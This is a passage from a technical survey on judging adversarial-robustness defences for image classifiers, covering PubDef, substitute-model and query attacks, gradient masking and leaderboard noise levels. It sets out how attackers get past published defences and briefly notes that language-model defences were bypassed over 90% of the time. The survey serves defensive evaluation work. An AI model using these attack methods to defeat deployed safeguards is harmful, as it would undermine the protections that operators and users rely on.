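PubDef, the resulting defence, trains on PGD examples from one public model in each of four groups: ordinary models, models adversarially trained in the ℓ∞ norm, models adversarially trained in the ℓ2 norm, and models trained to cope with corrupted pictures. There were too few public ℓ2 models for ImageNet and for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, so PubDef uses three groups for those datasets. The altered pictures don't depend on the network in training, so the developer can compute them once in advance. Its designers estimate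 that 50 rounds of PubDef training take about half as long as adversarial training.

They tested PubDef with 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, or 264 attacks in all:

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 68.8% | 32.8% |
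| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.5% | 62.3% |

Their main result is the 62% against 36% on ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 78%, compared with 80% for the undefended network. The defence also worked against attacks it hadn't trained on. Testing on the full set of 264 attacks, instead of the few used in training, reduced accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet.

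The ImageNet comparison probably overstates PubDef's advantage. The adversarially trained network is the ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues, and a ResNet-50 from the same paper is on the list of 24 public models. If it is the same network and nobody excluded it, its 36% accuracy was measured against an attack computed on the network itself, so the attacker effectively had full knowledge. That is fair under the stated rules because the network is public, but an operator who adversarially trained a private network would probably do better than 36%. On CIFAR-10, where the list doesn't include the network used for comparison, PubDef still led by about 20 points.

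The last column also gives accuracy under the single attack that was most successful across the whole test set. An attacker allowed to submit several pictures could try one attack after another, so the stricter per-picture count would fit the threat model better.

### What PubDef gives up

Sitawarin and colleagues report that an attacker with full knowledge can reduce PubDef's accuracy to 0% by running PGD with enough steps. Attacks that query the model also reduce its accuracy greatly. On CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy under Square Attack with 1,000 queries was 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network.

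A further test added an existing defence, a little random noise on every input, which confuses attackers who learn from small changes in the output. With the stronger of two noise settings, accuracy under attack was 79.8% for PubDef and 78.9% for the adversarially trained network. Most of PubDef's recovery came from the noise, since even an otherwise undefended network reached 66.2% with it. The noise also reduced PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. An attacker who knows about the noise could send each picture several times and average the answers, though this would use up the 1,000 queries faster.

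PubDef may still be worth using even if its accuracy against fully informed attackers is zero. Suppose a share q of all pictures comes from such attackers and PubDef misclassifies all of them. Its overall accuracy on ImageNet is then 78.5(1 − q)%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy is at most (63.0(1 − q) + 36.2q)%, because a fully informed attacker could always use the transfer attacks. PubDef is therefore more accurate as long as q is below about 30%, a far larger share of attacks than most systems face. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. For a malware detector, one successful attack may do more harm than thousands of ordinary errors, and an attacker who finds a reliable method will use it again.

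PubDef also depends heavily on which public models its designers thought of. When they left the ℓ2 group out of training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.6% to 60.1%, and without the corruption group it fell to 56.9%. Both figures are below the 68.8% for adversarial training. In each case the most successful attack came from the group left out. PubDef generalises well to new models of a familiar kind, but somebody could publish a new kind of model after the defence is in use.

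### Attackers who train their own substitutes

The assumption that attackers can't train a network is the easiest to challenge. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could collect pictures, have people or the target model label them for the attacker, and then train a private substitute. The pictures needn't come from the target's training set. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), which studies how to copy a model, considers an attack on a model trained on a billion private labelled images. The attacker uses part of a public set of 1.3 million images, without their labels.

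*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine recent defences against attackers of this kind on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Full-knowledge attacks had already beaten several of the nine, including four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined. Mahmood and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences would still work if the attacker couldn't see the parameters.

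Their weaker attacker knows nothing about the defence and trains a substitute on the training pictures with their original labels. The stronger one, which they call adaptive, replaces those labels with the defended system's own. The substitute then learns to copy the defended system, including any odd behaviour the defence introduces. The attacker runs six standard attacks on the substitute and submits the results to the defended system. To vary the adaptive attacker's strength, they supplied 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, 1% is only 500 pictures, but the attacker can generate more and have the defended system label those too.

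Seven of the nine defences raised accuracy on attacked pictures by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network, so hiding the parameters didn't make most of them effective. Someone who only wants to make attacks harder might still accept a gain of that size if accuracy on clean pictures doesn't fall much. Mahmood and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that rely on queries alone, arguing that a little randomness in the defence is often enough to stop them. PubDef's 8.8% shows how much this omission can miss when a defence has no randomness.

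Ge and colleagues make a more general case for testing defences against attackers who build substitutes. Their "translucent-box" attacker has the training recipe but not the parameters. They agree that security under full knowledge is the ultimate goal, but think progress against this attacker is worth having in the meantime. Such an attacker is realistic because published papers usually describe the architecture, the training process, the defence and the data. The test is also consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the attacker knows the defence.

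If a defence works better against this attacker than under full knowledge, the extra protection must come from randomness in training, because two runs of the same recipe produce different parameters. An attacker can get round some of this randomness by training several substitutes. Ge and colleagues point out that evaluators usually use only one, which makes defences look better than they are. They propose a stronger procedure:

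1. Train 16 networks with the same recipe and defence.
2. Search for alterations that fool eight of them at once, by minimising the size of the alteration plus a weighted sum of eight losses, each of which is low when that network gives the wrong label the attacker wants.
3. Take one of the other eight as the target, and keep only the altered pictures that fool at least five of the remaining seven.
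4. Try those pictures on the target, then repeat with each of the other networks as the target.

Across nine training schemes, pictures that fooled eight networks transferred much more often than pictures made to fool one, when the alterations were the same size. Screening them on the other seven networks raised the rate further. But fooling eight networks at once takes a larger alteration. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the alteration's average ℓ2 length was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for fooling a single network.

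The success rate after screening is useful for judging an attacker who needs only one picture that works and can choose which to send. It isn't comparable with robust accuracy, because it leaves out pictures for which the attacker found nothing good enough.

### Defences with a secret key

Another approach is to publish nearly everything and keep only a short key secret. Hu, Nalisnick and Welling (2022), in *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption*, consider a self-driving car, which has no time to query a remote server and must carry its classifier on board. They think the key should be easier to keep private than the parameters of a large network.

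The defence scrambles the picture, cleans it with a denoiser, unscrambles it and then classifies it. The scrambling uses a key, which is a list of strip widths that add up to the width of the picture, such as (2, 16, 8, 4, 1, 1) for a CIFAR-10 picture 32 pixels wide. It cuts the picture into vertical strips of those widths, cuts each strip into blocks of 32 pixels, and lays each block out as one row of the new picture. The designers train the denoiser on pictures scrambled with one key, so an attacker who trains a copy with a different key gets a different denoiser and a less useful gradient.

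Hu and colleagues test three levels of leakage. At the "light" level the attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the denoiser, at the "medium" level only those of the classifier, and at the "dark" level neither. The attacker never has the key, but always knows the design and can train a copy. At the dark level, they ran 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using gradients computed in up to four ways, and reported the lowest accuracy:

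| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.28% | 7.11% |
| Adversarial training | 84.74% | 70.16% |
| Denoiser without scrambling | 93.58% | 62.37% |
| Denoiser with secret key | 92.43% | 77.87% |

The key added about 15 points to accuracy, which generally improved as more of the system stayed secret. But at the light level, an attacker who drew a new random key at every step of PGD greatly reduced accuracy. The designers responded by scrambling each picture twice, which stopped this attack. A better attack might still succeed, for example one that averaged over many draws at each step, as in expectation over transformation, instead of using only one.

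The key may be harder to protect than Hu and colleagues suggest. The car needs it for every picture, so someone who can extract the parameters from the car's memory may well find the key there too. There are also only about 47 million keys for pictures 32 pixels wide, so an attacker who has the denoiser could try them one by one and see which gives the cleanest pictures. At 1,000 keys a second, this would take about 13 hours. Pictures 256 pixels wide have about 10^63 keys, which is too many to search this way.

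When the attacker's copy used the defender's own key, accuracy was much lower. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets that the defender can easily replace, but changing the key here requires training a new denoiser. Hu and colleagues suggest training many denoisers with different keys and picking one at random for each picture, but leave this for future work. They did not test an important attacker, one who trains a substitute on the system's answers.

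Sitawarin and colleagues face the same difficulty with PubDef, which depends on keeping all the model's parameters secret. They say the defence is suitable only where the operator can do this, because attackers can reverse-engineer a model that runs on users' devices. They cite studies of Google's phishing filter and Tesla's Autopilot as examples.

### Why some attackers cannot be ranked

It would be convenient to arrange all these attackers on one scale, from least to most informed, and test a defence at each point. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, show why this isn't possible. They sort an attacker's information into four categories: the model, the data, the training process and the defence. They represent each piece of information as an oracle, an imaginary device that takes a picture and returns what the attacker is entitled to know. In the basic case, oracle O₁ dominates O₂ if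 the attacker can work out everything O₂ returns from what O₁ returns:

$$O_2 \sqsubset O_1 \quad\text{if}\quad O_2(x)=g\big(O_1(x)\big)\ \text{ for every picture } x$$

where g is some program that runs in a reasonable time.

An attacker with the model's parameters can run it to get its scores, and an attacker with the scores can find the predicted class by picking the highest. Neither step works in reverse. Two models might give the same class for every picture but different scores for at least one picture, and an attacker who sees only classes could never tell the models apart. Likewise, for a nonlinear model, any finite number of scores is compatible with infinitely many sets of parameters, so an attacker can train a good imitation from the scores but can't be sure of recovering the original.

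Other pairs have no order. For example, neither the model's scores nor its exact architecture reveals the other. An attacker who has the parameters but doesn't know about the defence can't be ranked against one who knows the defence and the whole training recipe but has no parameters. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore draw a branching diagram for each category, in which a line connects two attackers only if one knows everything the other does. An attacker who has two unranked pieces of information sits above an attacker who has only one of them.

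When two attackers can't be ranked, which one is more dangerous may depend on the defence. In Sitawarin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the best transfer attack, which used public models, reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 68.8%, while Square Attack with 100 queries reduced it to 77.9%. Against PubDef, the transfer attack reduced accuracy to 88.6% and Square Attack, again with 100 queries, reduced it to 55.2%. A designer who tested only one of these attackers could reach the wrong conclusion about which network was safer.

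Fenaux and Kerschbaum also compared success rates from recent attack papers, counting any wrong answer as a success. On undefended ImageNet networks, the best transfer attack succeeded 93% of the time on average, compared with 96% to 100% for attackers who had the parameters. They conclude that knowing the training data and process can nearly make up for not having the parameters.

Their evidence is weaker for defended networks. On CIFAR-10, one transfer attack averaged 47.5% and two full-knowledge attacks about 42%, but the averages cover different networks, and the transfer attack's included several with a weaker defence. On the one network with the PGD-based adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the transfer attack's rate was 21.6%, and that network already misclassified 12.9% of unaltered pictures.

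### What a partial-knowledge claim must specify

The claim that a defence is "robust to black-box attacks" is hard to test, because the designer can always say that a successful attacker knew too much. To make it testable, the designer has to specify in advance what the attacker knows in each of Fenaux and Kerschbaum's four categories. They found that most of the transfer attacks they studied gave the attacker the target's training process, but the papers didn't list this as an assumption. Results for an attacker with the training data and process may be weak evidence about an attacker with neither.

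The claim should also state limits on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can query the system, the designer should say how many queries are allowed and whether the system returns scores or only classes. If the attacker can train substitute models, the designer should say how many, since Ge and colleagues showed that the number matters, and also which pictures the attacker can train on and where the labels come from. The designer should also give the norm and noise level, as under full knowledge.

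PubDef's claim largely meets this standard. PubDef's designers name the public models and attack algorithms, rule out training and repeated queries, and limit the claim to the ℓ∞ norm. If someone finds a public model that produces a more successful attack within those rules, the robust accuracy is lower than reported. If someone succeeds by training a substitute, that doesn't disprove the claim, but it shows that one of its assumptions may not hold in practice.

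If a defence relies on a secret, the designer should say who holds it, how an attacker might obtain it and what replacing it would involve. The designer should also report the accuracy with the secret exposed next to the main result. For PubDef on ImageNet, that means printing 0% beside the 62%, so that an operator can see how far accuracy would fall if the parameters leaked.

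## Does accuracy under partial knowledge predict accuracy under full knowledge?

High accuracy against an attacker with partial knowledge is almost useless for predicting accuracy under full knowledge. Gaps as wide as PubDef's are not rare, so running only the partial-knowledge test is not enough. Accuracy under full knowledge predicts accuracy under partial knowledge much better, but only if the full-knowledge attack was competent.

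### Defences that researchers measured both ways

According to Uesato and colleagues, the denoiser that Athalye and Carlini broke won a 2017 competition in which it faced more than 100 attackers who didn't know which defence was in use. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked it with examples computed on a separate network, and its accuracy fell from 76.6% on clean pictures to 71.9% under FGSM and 59.8% under DeepFool. Uesato and colleagues gave the attacker the classifier but not the denoiser, and measured 75% accuracy at ε = 2/255. When they ran PGD through both at the same noise level, accuracy was 0%. At ε = 4/255, Athalye and Carlini made the model give a wrong label of their choice every time.

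The table below compares this case with five others. The figures are dated, since all six defences are from 2017 and 2018 and attacks have improved since then. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured their own defence, *Divide, Denoise, and Defend* (D3), and the other figures come from Uesato and colleagues.

| Defence | Data and noise level | Weaker attack | Accuracy | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
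|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | PGD on the undefended model | 15% | SPSA on the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | Attack on 21 fixed versions of the defence | 36% | Gradients from fresh random versions | under 1% |
| Denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | Attack on the undefended model | 75% | PGD on the whole system | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM on the undefended model | 75% | SPSA on the whole system | under 10% |
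| D3 | ImageNet, 6% of the picture's ℓ2 length | DeepFool, ignoring the defence | 64.4% | DeepFool with BPDA | 13.0%, or 34.3% with added randomness |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SPSA | 51% | PGD | 47% |

JPEG compression saves each picture in a format that discards fine detail. PixelDefend adjusts each picture until an image-generating network rates it as more typical of the training data. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend scores 24 points higher than adversarial training in the first accuracy column and at least 37 points lower in the second. The weaker attacks differed between the two defences, so the 24-point gap isn't a fair comparison, but an evaluator who had only the first column would have picked the wrong defence.

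Some of these gaps have little to do with what the attacker knows. SPSA needs only a model's outputs, so an outsider with enough queries could in principle have run the attacks that beat JPEG compression and PixelDefend. For these two defences, accuracy under one kind of partial-knowledge attack did not predict accuracy under another. In the original evaluation of random resizing, the attacker already had the model's parameters. The attack failed because it prepared for 21 fixed combinations of resizing and padding, and the defence then chose a new one at random. The denoiser and D3 provide the clearest evidence on the question, because their stronger attacks differ from the weaker ones mainly in taking the defence into account.

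D3 cuts a picture into overlapping patches and rebuilds each one from a few patches taken from clean pictures. Its designers compared it with the defences of Guo and colleagues, including image quilting, which also rebuilds pictures from clean patches. The defences had similar accuracy against DeepFool when the attacker had neither the parameters nor the defence. D3 scored 64.8% and quilting 65.2%. Three other results for that test, from D3 with different settings and from quilting combined with other transformations, were between 63% and 66%, and the highest was 67.1%. When the attacker had the parameters but still ignored the defence, D3 scored 64.4% and quilting 34.5%. (The quilting network wasn't quite the same in both tests, since its clean accuracy was 70.1% in one and 66.9% in the other.) Under full knowledge, quilting fell to 0%.

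D3's full-knowledge accuracy of 34.3% is probably too high. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer, and then scaled that alteration to 6% of the picture's length. They didn't search for the most damaging alteration of that size. Making D3 choose its patches partly at random raised accuracy from 13.0% to 34.3%, but they mention no averaging over the random choices in the attack. Against an attack that doesn't average, accuracy would rise like this even if the randomness added no real protection.

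### The obscurity bound

Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to a given attack, the gap between its measured and true robustness, through the average loss. If every wrong answer costs 1 and every right answer costs 0, the definition comes down to a subtraction. Write A(f) for the model's accuracy under attack f, and A* for its true robust accuracy:

$$\text{obscurity to } f \;=\; A(f)-A^{*}\;\ge\;A(f)-A(g)$$

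where g is any other attack that respects the same noise level. A(g) can't be lower than A*, so subtracting A(g) from A(f) gives a minimum for the obscurity even though nobody knows A*. This minimum is the obscurity bound. For random resizing and padding, the designers' attack left 36% and the stronger attack left under 1%, so the bound is more than 35 points.

If the stronger attack reduces accuracy to zero, the bound is exact, because A* can't be negative. The denoiser's obscurity to the attack on the undefended model was exactly 75 points, and JPEG compression's was 15.

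A small bound is harder to interpret. For adversarial training, the original attack was PGD, and SPSA did slightly worse, so the comparison shows no obscurity. That could mean that PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples, or that both attacks missed the same ones. Uesato and colleagues call their evidence on this point "far from conclusive", though it agrees with other work on PGD. They suspect that PixelDefend has more obscurity than their attack revealed. The defence runs a long optimisation for every picture, which makes attacks on it slow, and a longer attack might well have reduced accuracy below 10%.

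They chose four of the five defences because they expected a large gap, and adversarial training because they didn't. They were right about all five, which is good evidence that someone who studies a defence can often predict whether its reported accuracy will hold against an attacker with full knowledge. Because they looked for defences with a large gap, their results can't be used to estimate how many published defences have one.

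### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is a better source for a rate, because it examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness under full knowledge without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradients that an attacker couldn't use. The cause was an operation with no useful gradient, random choices for every picture or, as in PixelDefend, a chain of computation so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew far too large as it was calculated backwards.

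The attacks used the noise level set in each paper. They cut accuracy to 0% for four of the seven methods, and to 5% and 9% for two more. The seventh, a defence for MNIST, kept 55% accuracy, so the attack succeeded only partly. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, as its designers had claimed, and the other kept 15% at about half that noise level.

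Athalye and Carlini also tested the two defences that another conference, CVPR, published that year with white-box claims: the denoiser and Pixel Deflection, which replaces some pixels at random with nearby ones and then smooths the result. BPDA reduced Pixel Deflection's accuracy to 0% at 4/255. The attackers could also choose the wrong label for 97% of pictures. They counted a picture only if the randomised model gave that label in nine runs out of ten.

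The defences that Uesato and colleagues tested all come from these same papers. Counting each defence once, the 2018 re-tests covered 11. Eight failed completely, one failed partly, and the two based on adversarial training held up. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defences they examined, which they had picked to cover a variety of designs. No single attack strategy would have worked on all of them.

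These counts are only indirect evidence about partial knowledge. Designers had claimed that the nine ICLR methods could withstand an attacker who knew everything, and most of the 13 later papers included an adaptive attack, so the re-tests mainly show that designers' own full-knowledge attacks were often weak. But an attacker who has the parameters and can't get a usable gradient from them is in practice in much the same position as one who doesn't have them, and in both cases the measured accuracy reflects what the attack lacked.

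Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with large random numbers added to its scores, which pushed it to separate the correct class from the rest by a wide margin. The network's accuracy was 88.07% against PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, and 0.0% against PGD with a loss based on the gap between the correct class and the strongest wrong one. Both attackers had full knowledge, and only the loss differed. Park and colleagues think the first attack got stuck at a local maximum. Another likely cause is that wide margins mean large scores, and cross-entropy gradients vanish when scores are large.

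They also combined this training with adversarial training, and the result was slightly worse than adversarial training alone. The combined network appeared much better under the cross-entropy attack, where accuracy rose from 47.95% to 82.03%, but accuracy under the other attack fell from 48.61% to 42.09%.

The same pattern has since appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For the majority of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

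### More knowledge never helps the defender

A fully informed attacker can run any attack that a partly informed one can. If 𝒜_P is the set of attacks open to the partly informed attacker and 𝒜_F the set open to the fully informed one, then 𝒜_F contains everything in 𝒜_P, and

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_F} A(a)\;\le\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_P} A(a)$$

Evaluators can use this inequality as a check. Suppose a full-knowledge attack leaves 50% accuracy and a partial-knowledge attack leaves 10%, on the same model and pictures and at the same noise level. The full-knowledge attack must have failed, usually because of gradient masking, and the true accuracy under full knowledge is at most 10%.

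The defence in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (Folz, Palacio and colleagues, 2018) fails this check by a wide margin. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The designers trained the autoencoder on about 100 million photographs, then retrained only the rebuilding half so that the rebuilt picture would keep what a particular classifier needs. The compressing half learned nothing about labels, and gradients that pass back through it mostly pick out edges and other structure. An attacker who follows these gradients changes features that matter for rebuilding the picture but matter little for classifying it.

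Folz and colleagues put the autoencoder in front of a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, and the combined system had 75% accuracy on clean images. They tried three attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps), and an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses optimisation to search for a small alteration. They computed each attack both with gradients passed through the autoencoder and with gradients from the classifier alone. The table gives the defended system's accuracy, with the average ℓ2 length of the alteration relative to the picture in brackets.

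| Attack | Gradients through the defence | Gradients from the bare classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.3% (0.033) | 14.4% (0.033) |
| BIM | 41.2% (0.070) | 0.08% (0.052) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 36.7% (0.073) | 8.5% (0.055) |

For all three attacks, the attacker who ignored the defence did far more damage, and for two of them did so with a smaller alteration. The appendix that gives these figures seems to swap the attacked network and the source of the gradients, but the paper's text and worked example both fit the reading given here.

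The attack in the right-hand column needs only the undefended classifier, so it is a defence-unaware attack, and anyone able to run the attacks in the middle column could run it too. At an alteration of about 5%, the system's accuracy under full knowledge was therefore at most 0.08%. Folz and colleagues instead treated the column as a simulation of an especially dangerous attacker who had found a way round the defence, and they described that situation as hypothetical.

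Another of their experiments shows how little the autoencoder's gradients helped the attack. BIM cut the bare classifier's accuracy to 0.02% when it used that classifier's own gradients. When it used the combined system's gradients instead, the bare classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures was 63%. They proposed a separate defence based on this result, in which the operator lets attackers see the combined system's gradients and then removes the autoencoder. It works only against an attacker who can't get gradients from an ordinary ResNet-50.

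They also tried adding random noise to each picture before it reached the autoencoder. With the best setting, accuracy against the BIM attack rose from 0.08% to 33%. But they computed that attack without accounting for the noise, so they had again tested a defence only against an attacker who didn't know about it.

PixelDefend's results contained a similar warning. The paper reports both a gradient attack on the whole system and a transfer attack from the undefended network. The strongest attack was the transfer version of FGSM, a single step computed without the defence. In hindsight, this was a sign that the gradient attack on the whole system wasn't working.

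The simplest version of the check uses no substitute network or guided search. *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests drawing 100,000 or more random points within the noise level. If one of them fools the model on a picture where the gradient attack failed, something is wrong with the gradient attack, because random noise is normally a much weaker attack.

Checking each picture is better than comparing averages, since a full-knowledge attack might do better overall and still fail on pictures where a simpler attack succeeds. On Uesato and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the share of pictures on which SPSA succeeded and PGD failed was reassuringly low, at 0.2%. A share of 5% would have been a reason to re-examine PGD, even though PGD did better on average.

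Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because the check can't detect a fault that weakens every attack the evaluator tried. D3 passes, with accuracy of 64.8% against the least informed attacker, 64.4% against the next and 34.3% against the best informed, but the last figure is still doubtful.

### Models trained to withstand full-knowledge attacks

Most of the evidence so far concerns defences that did well under partial knowledge and badly under full knowledge. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) instead tested models that already had a good record under full knowledge. The abstract lists 13 black-box attacks and eight defences, but the main comparison has 14 attacks and nine models. All the tests used ImageNet, with ε = 4/255 unless stated otherwise.

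The first experiment tested 13 attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. Nine of the attacks relied on transfer and four on queries, including two that combined queries with substitute networks. Eleven of the 13 succeeded more than 40% of the time against the ordinary network, and the best about 90%, but none reached 17% against the adversarially trained one. Quadrupling the number of queries for the two combined attacks didn't close the gap.

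The second experiment covered nine models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table shows success rates for seven of them under AutoAttack and three of the black-box attacks. Square Attack uses queries alone, TREMBA uses queries and substitutes, and LGV transfers examples from a substitute.

| Model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | TREMBA | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.06% | 2.27% |
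| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 3.56% | 2.92% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.22% | 2.58% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.34% | 0.92% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.14% | 0.91% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.25% | 1.03% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.47% | 1.07% |

The three ResNets had standard adversarial training. The other four had the same kind of training, but with much more varied data, longer schedules and larger networks, and they did better in every column. Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness under full knowledge can serve as a proxy for robustness under partial knowledge. The figures for these models support this, since no black-box attack was nearly as effective as AutoAttack. That result was partly guaranteed, because AutoAttack includes a version of Square Attack.

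The proxy is less reliable for ranking models. One of the other two models combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, and it was second on the leaderboard, with 58.50% robust accuracy. Against seven of the 14 black-box attacks, it did worse than models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network inside it is the cause, because most of the attackers' substitutes were ordinary networks too. This doesn't violate the inequality. Those seven attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against the plain models, and AutoAttack succeeded 25.48% of the time against the combined one, so the black-box attacks could succeed more often against the combined model than against the plain ones and still succeed less often than AutoAttack.

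The black-box figures also depend heavily on the substitutes. In a third experiment, the attackers used adversarially trained substitutes, and their success rate against robust targets rose by about 6 percentage points on average. The success rate of BASES, an attack that reweights several substitutes as it queries the target, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against Swin-L. One of its new substitutes was Swin-B, a smaller network of the same design from the same research group. Against an ordinary target, robust substitutes lowered the attacks' success rate by about 35 points. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 pictures and found that those of robust models resemble each other more than they resemble those of ordinary models, even across quite different designs.

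So the 1% success rate against Swin-L mostly reflected a poor choice of substitute model. Using it to measure robustness would have understated the success of attacks under partial knowledge by a factor of ten. With full knowledge, AutoAttack succeeded 26% of the time.

None of the nine models relies on random choices at test time or on hiding its gradients, and Djilani and colleagues name both as subjects for further work. Their results therefore can't show whether black-box attacks would expose a defence like PixelDefend. A model that only appears to withstand full-knowledge attacks might do less well against the 14 attacks.

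### Inference in each direction

True robust accuracy under full knowledge is a guaranteed minimum for accuracy against every other attacker, but a measured value is only an upper bound on that true accuracy, so it guarantees no such minimum. In the middle column of Folz and colleagues' results, accuracy against BIM was 41%, which seemed to be a minimum, yet a less informed attacker reduced accuracy to 0.08%. Inferring a minimum for other attackers from accuracy under full knowledge is strictly valid only with a mathematical proof of robustness. The inference is reasonable, though not certain, when the accuracy was measured with a strong set of attacks that passes the consistency check, and *RobustBlack* provides good evidence that it holds for adversarially trained models.

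Low accuracy under full knowledge is much less informative about accuracy against other attackers. Athalye and Carlini have usually seen such defences fail against black-box attacks too, but the result depends heavily on the attacker. JPEG compression and PixelDefend failed against an attack that needs only outputs, and seven of the nine defences that Mahmood and colleagues tested gave little protection against attackers who trained substitute models. Yet the denoiser held up against the attackers in a competition, who didn't know about it, and PubDef did so against 264 transfer attacks. An operator who is sure of facing only such attackers may reasonably use a defence that has zero accuracy under full knowledge.

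Accuracy under partial knowledge is an upper bound on accuracy under full knowledge. If it is low, the defence can be ruled out without a better-informed attack, as with JPEG compression, which scored 15% against an attacker who ignored it. High accuracy under partial knowledge does not show that a defence is robust. Two defences in the first table scored 75% under a weaker attack but turned out to have almost no robustness.

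A defence's design is sometimes a better guide to its accuracy under full knowledge than its results under partial knowledge. Park and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which adds a little random noise to the probabilities the network returns. On ImageNet, the strongest noise they tried cut the success rates of three query attacks from 69%, 100% and 92% to 0%, 1% and 6%. But the method doesn't change the network's parameters, so nearly every adversarial example that fooled the network without the noise should still fool it. The noise only makes these examples harder to find by comparing outputs. In tests on smaller images, a full-knowledge attacker overcame the defence by averaging over a small number of samples, and even a query attacker could overcome it after switching to a different search method.

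Partial-knowledge results might still be useful for comparing models that are already known to be similar. In the *RobustBlack* table, Square Attack ranks the seven models in the same order as AutoAttack, although the last four are too close together for their order to mean much. Its success rate is between 32% and 41% of AutoAttack's on every model. LGV doesn't match AutoAttack's order even among the three ResNets, since it succeeds least against ResNet-18, the weakest of them under AutoAttack. Its substitute was an ordinary WideResNet-50-2, which probably has more in common with the two larger ResNets.

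Multiplying Square Attack's success rate by three might predict the success rate of a full-knowledge attack on another adversarially trained network without randomness or masked gradients. For PubDef, the estimate would exceed 100%, because Square Attack already succeeds on most pictures there. For a network that returns noisy outputs, the estimate could be close to zero even if the model had no robustness at all. An evaluator would have to rule out such cases by attacking the model with full knowledge before trusting the estimate.

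## One noise level or the whole curve

The comparisons between attackers so far mostly held the noise level fixed. Most papers also report robust accuracy at a single level, usually the one that the RobustBench leaderboard uses. Several groups of researchers want evaluators to report a robustness curve instead, which plots robust accuracy against noise level. The curve starts at ε = 0, where robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and runs until the model gets every picture wrong.

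### RobustBench's fixed levels

RobustBench has four tables for norm-limited attacks, each with one dataset, one norm and one noise level. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 defended models across the four, the newest from 2024. These were the leading results in 2026:

| Dataset | Norm | Noise level | Defended models | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
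| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The first three rows use the best known robust accuracy. The ImageNet row uses Bunzel's figure for AutoAttack alone, which is probably a little high. That row's model uses MeanSparse, an add-on for networks that have already had adversarial training. On RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table, a MeanSparse network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but an attack using BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, which put it second. In the CIFAR-100 table, the same kind of attack lowered another MeanSparse network's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%.

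The main advantage of a fixed level is that every defence faces the same test. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, from 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% in the main CIFAR-10 table, nearly 30 percentage points behind the current leader at the same noise level. The leader is a much larger network and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, but its lead can't be due to an easier test. The leaderboard even marks the seven entries that use a level of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

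Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* that a standard test must also limit which defences can enter. They generally accept only models that have non-zero gradients, make no random choices and don't run an optimisation for each picture. They argue that one can mostly estimate the robustness of such models accurately without a custom attack, though they welcome custom attacks too.

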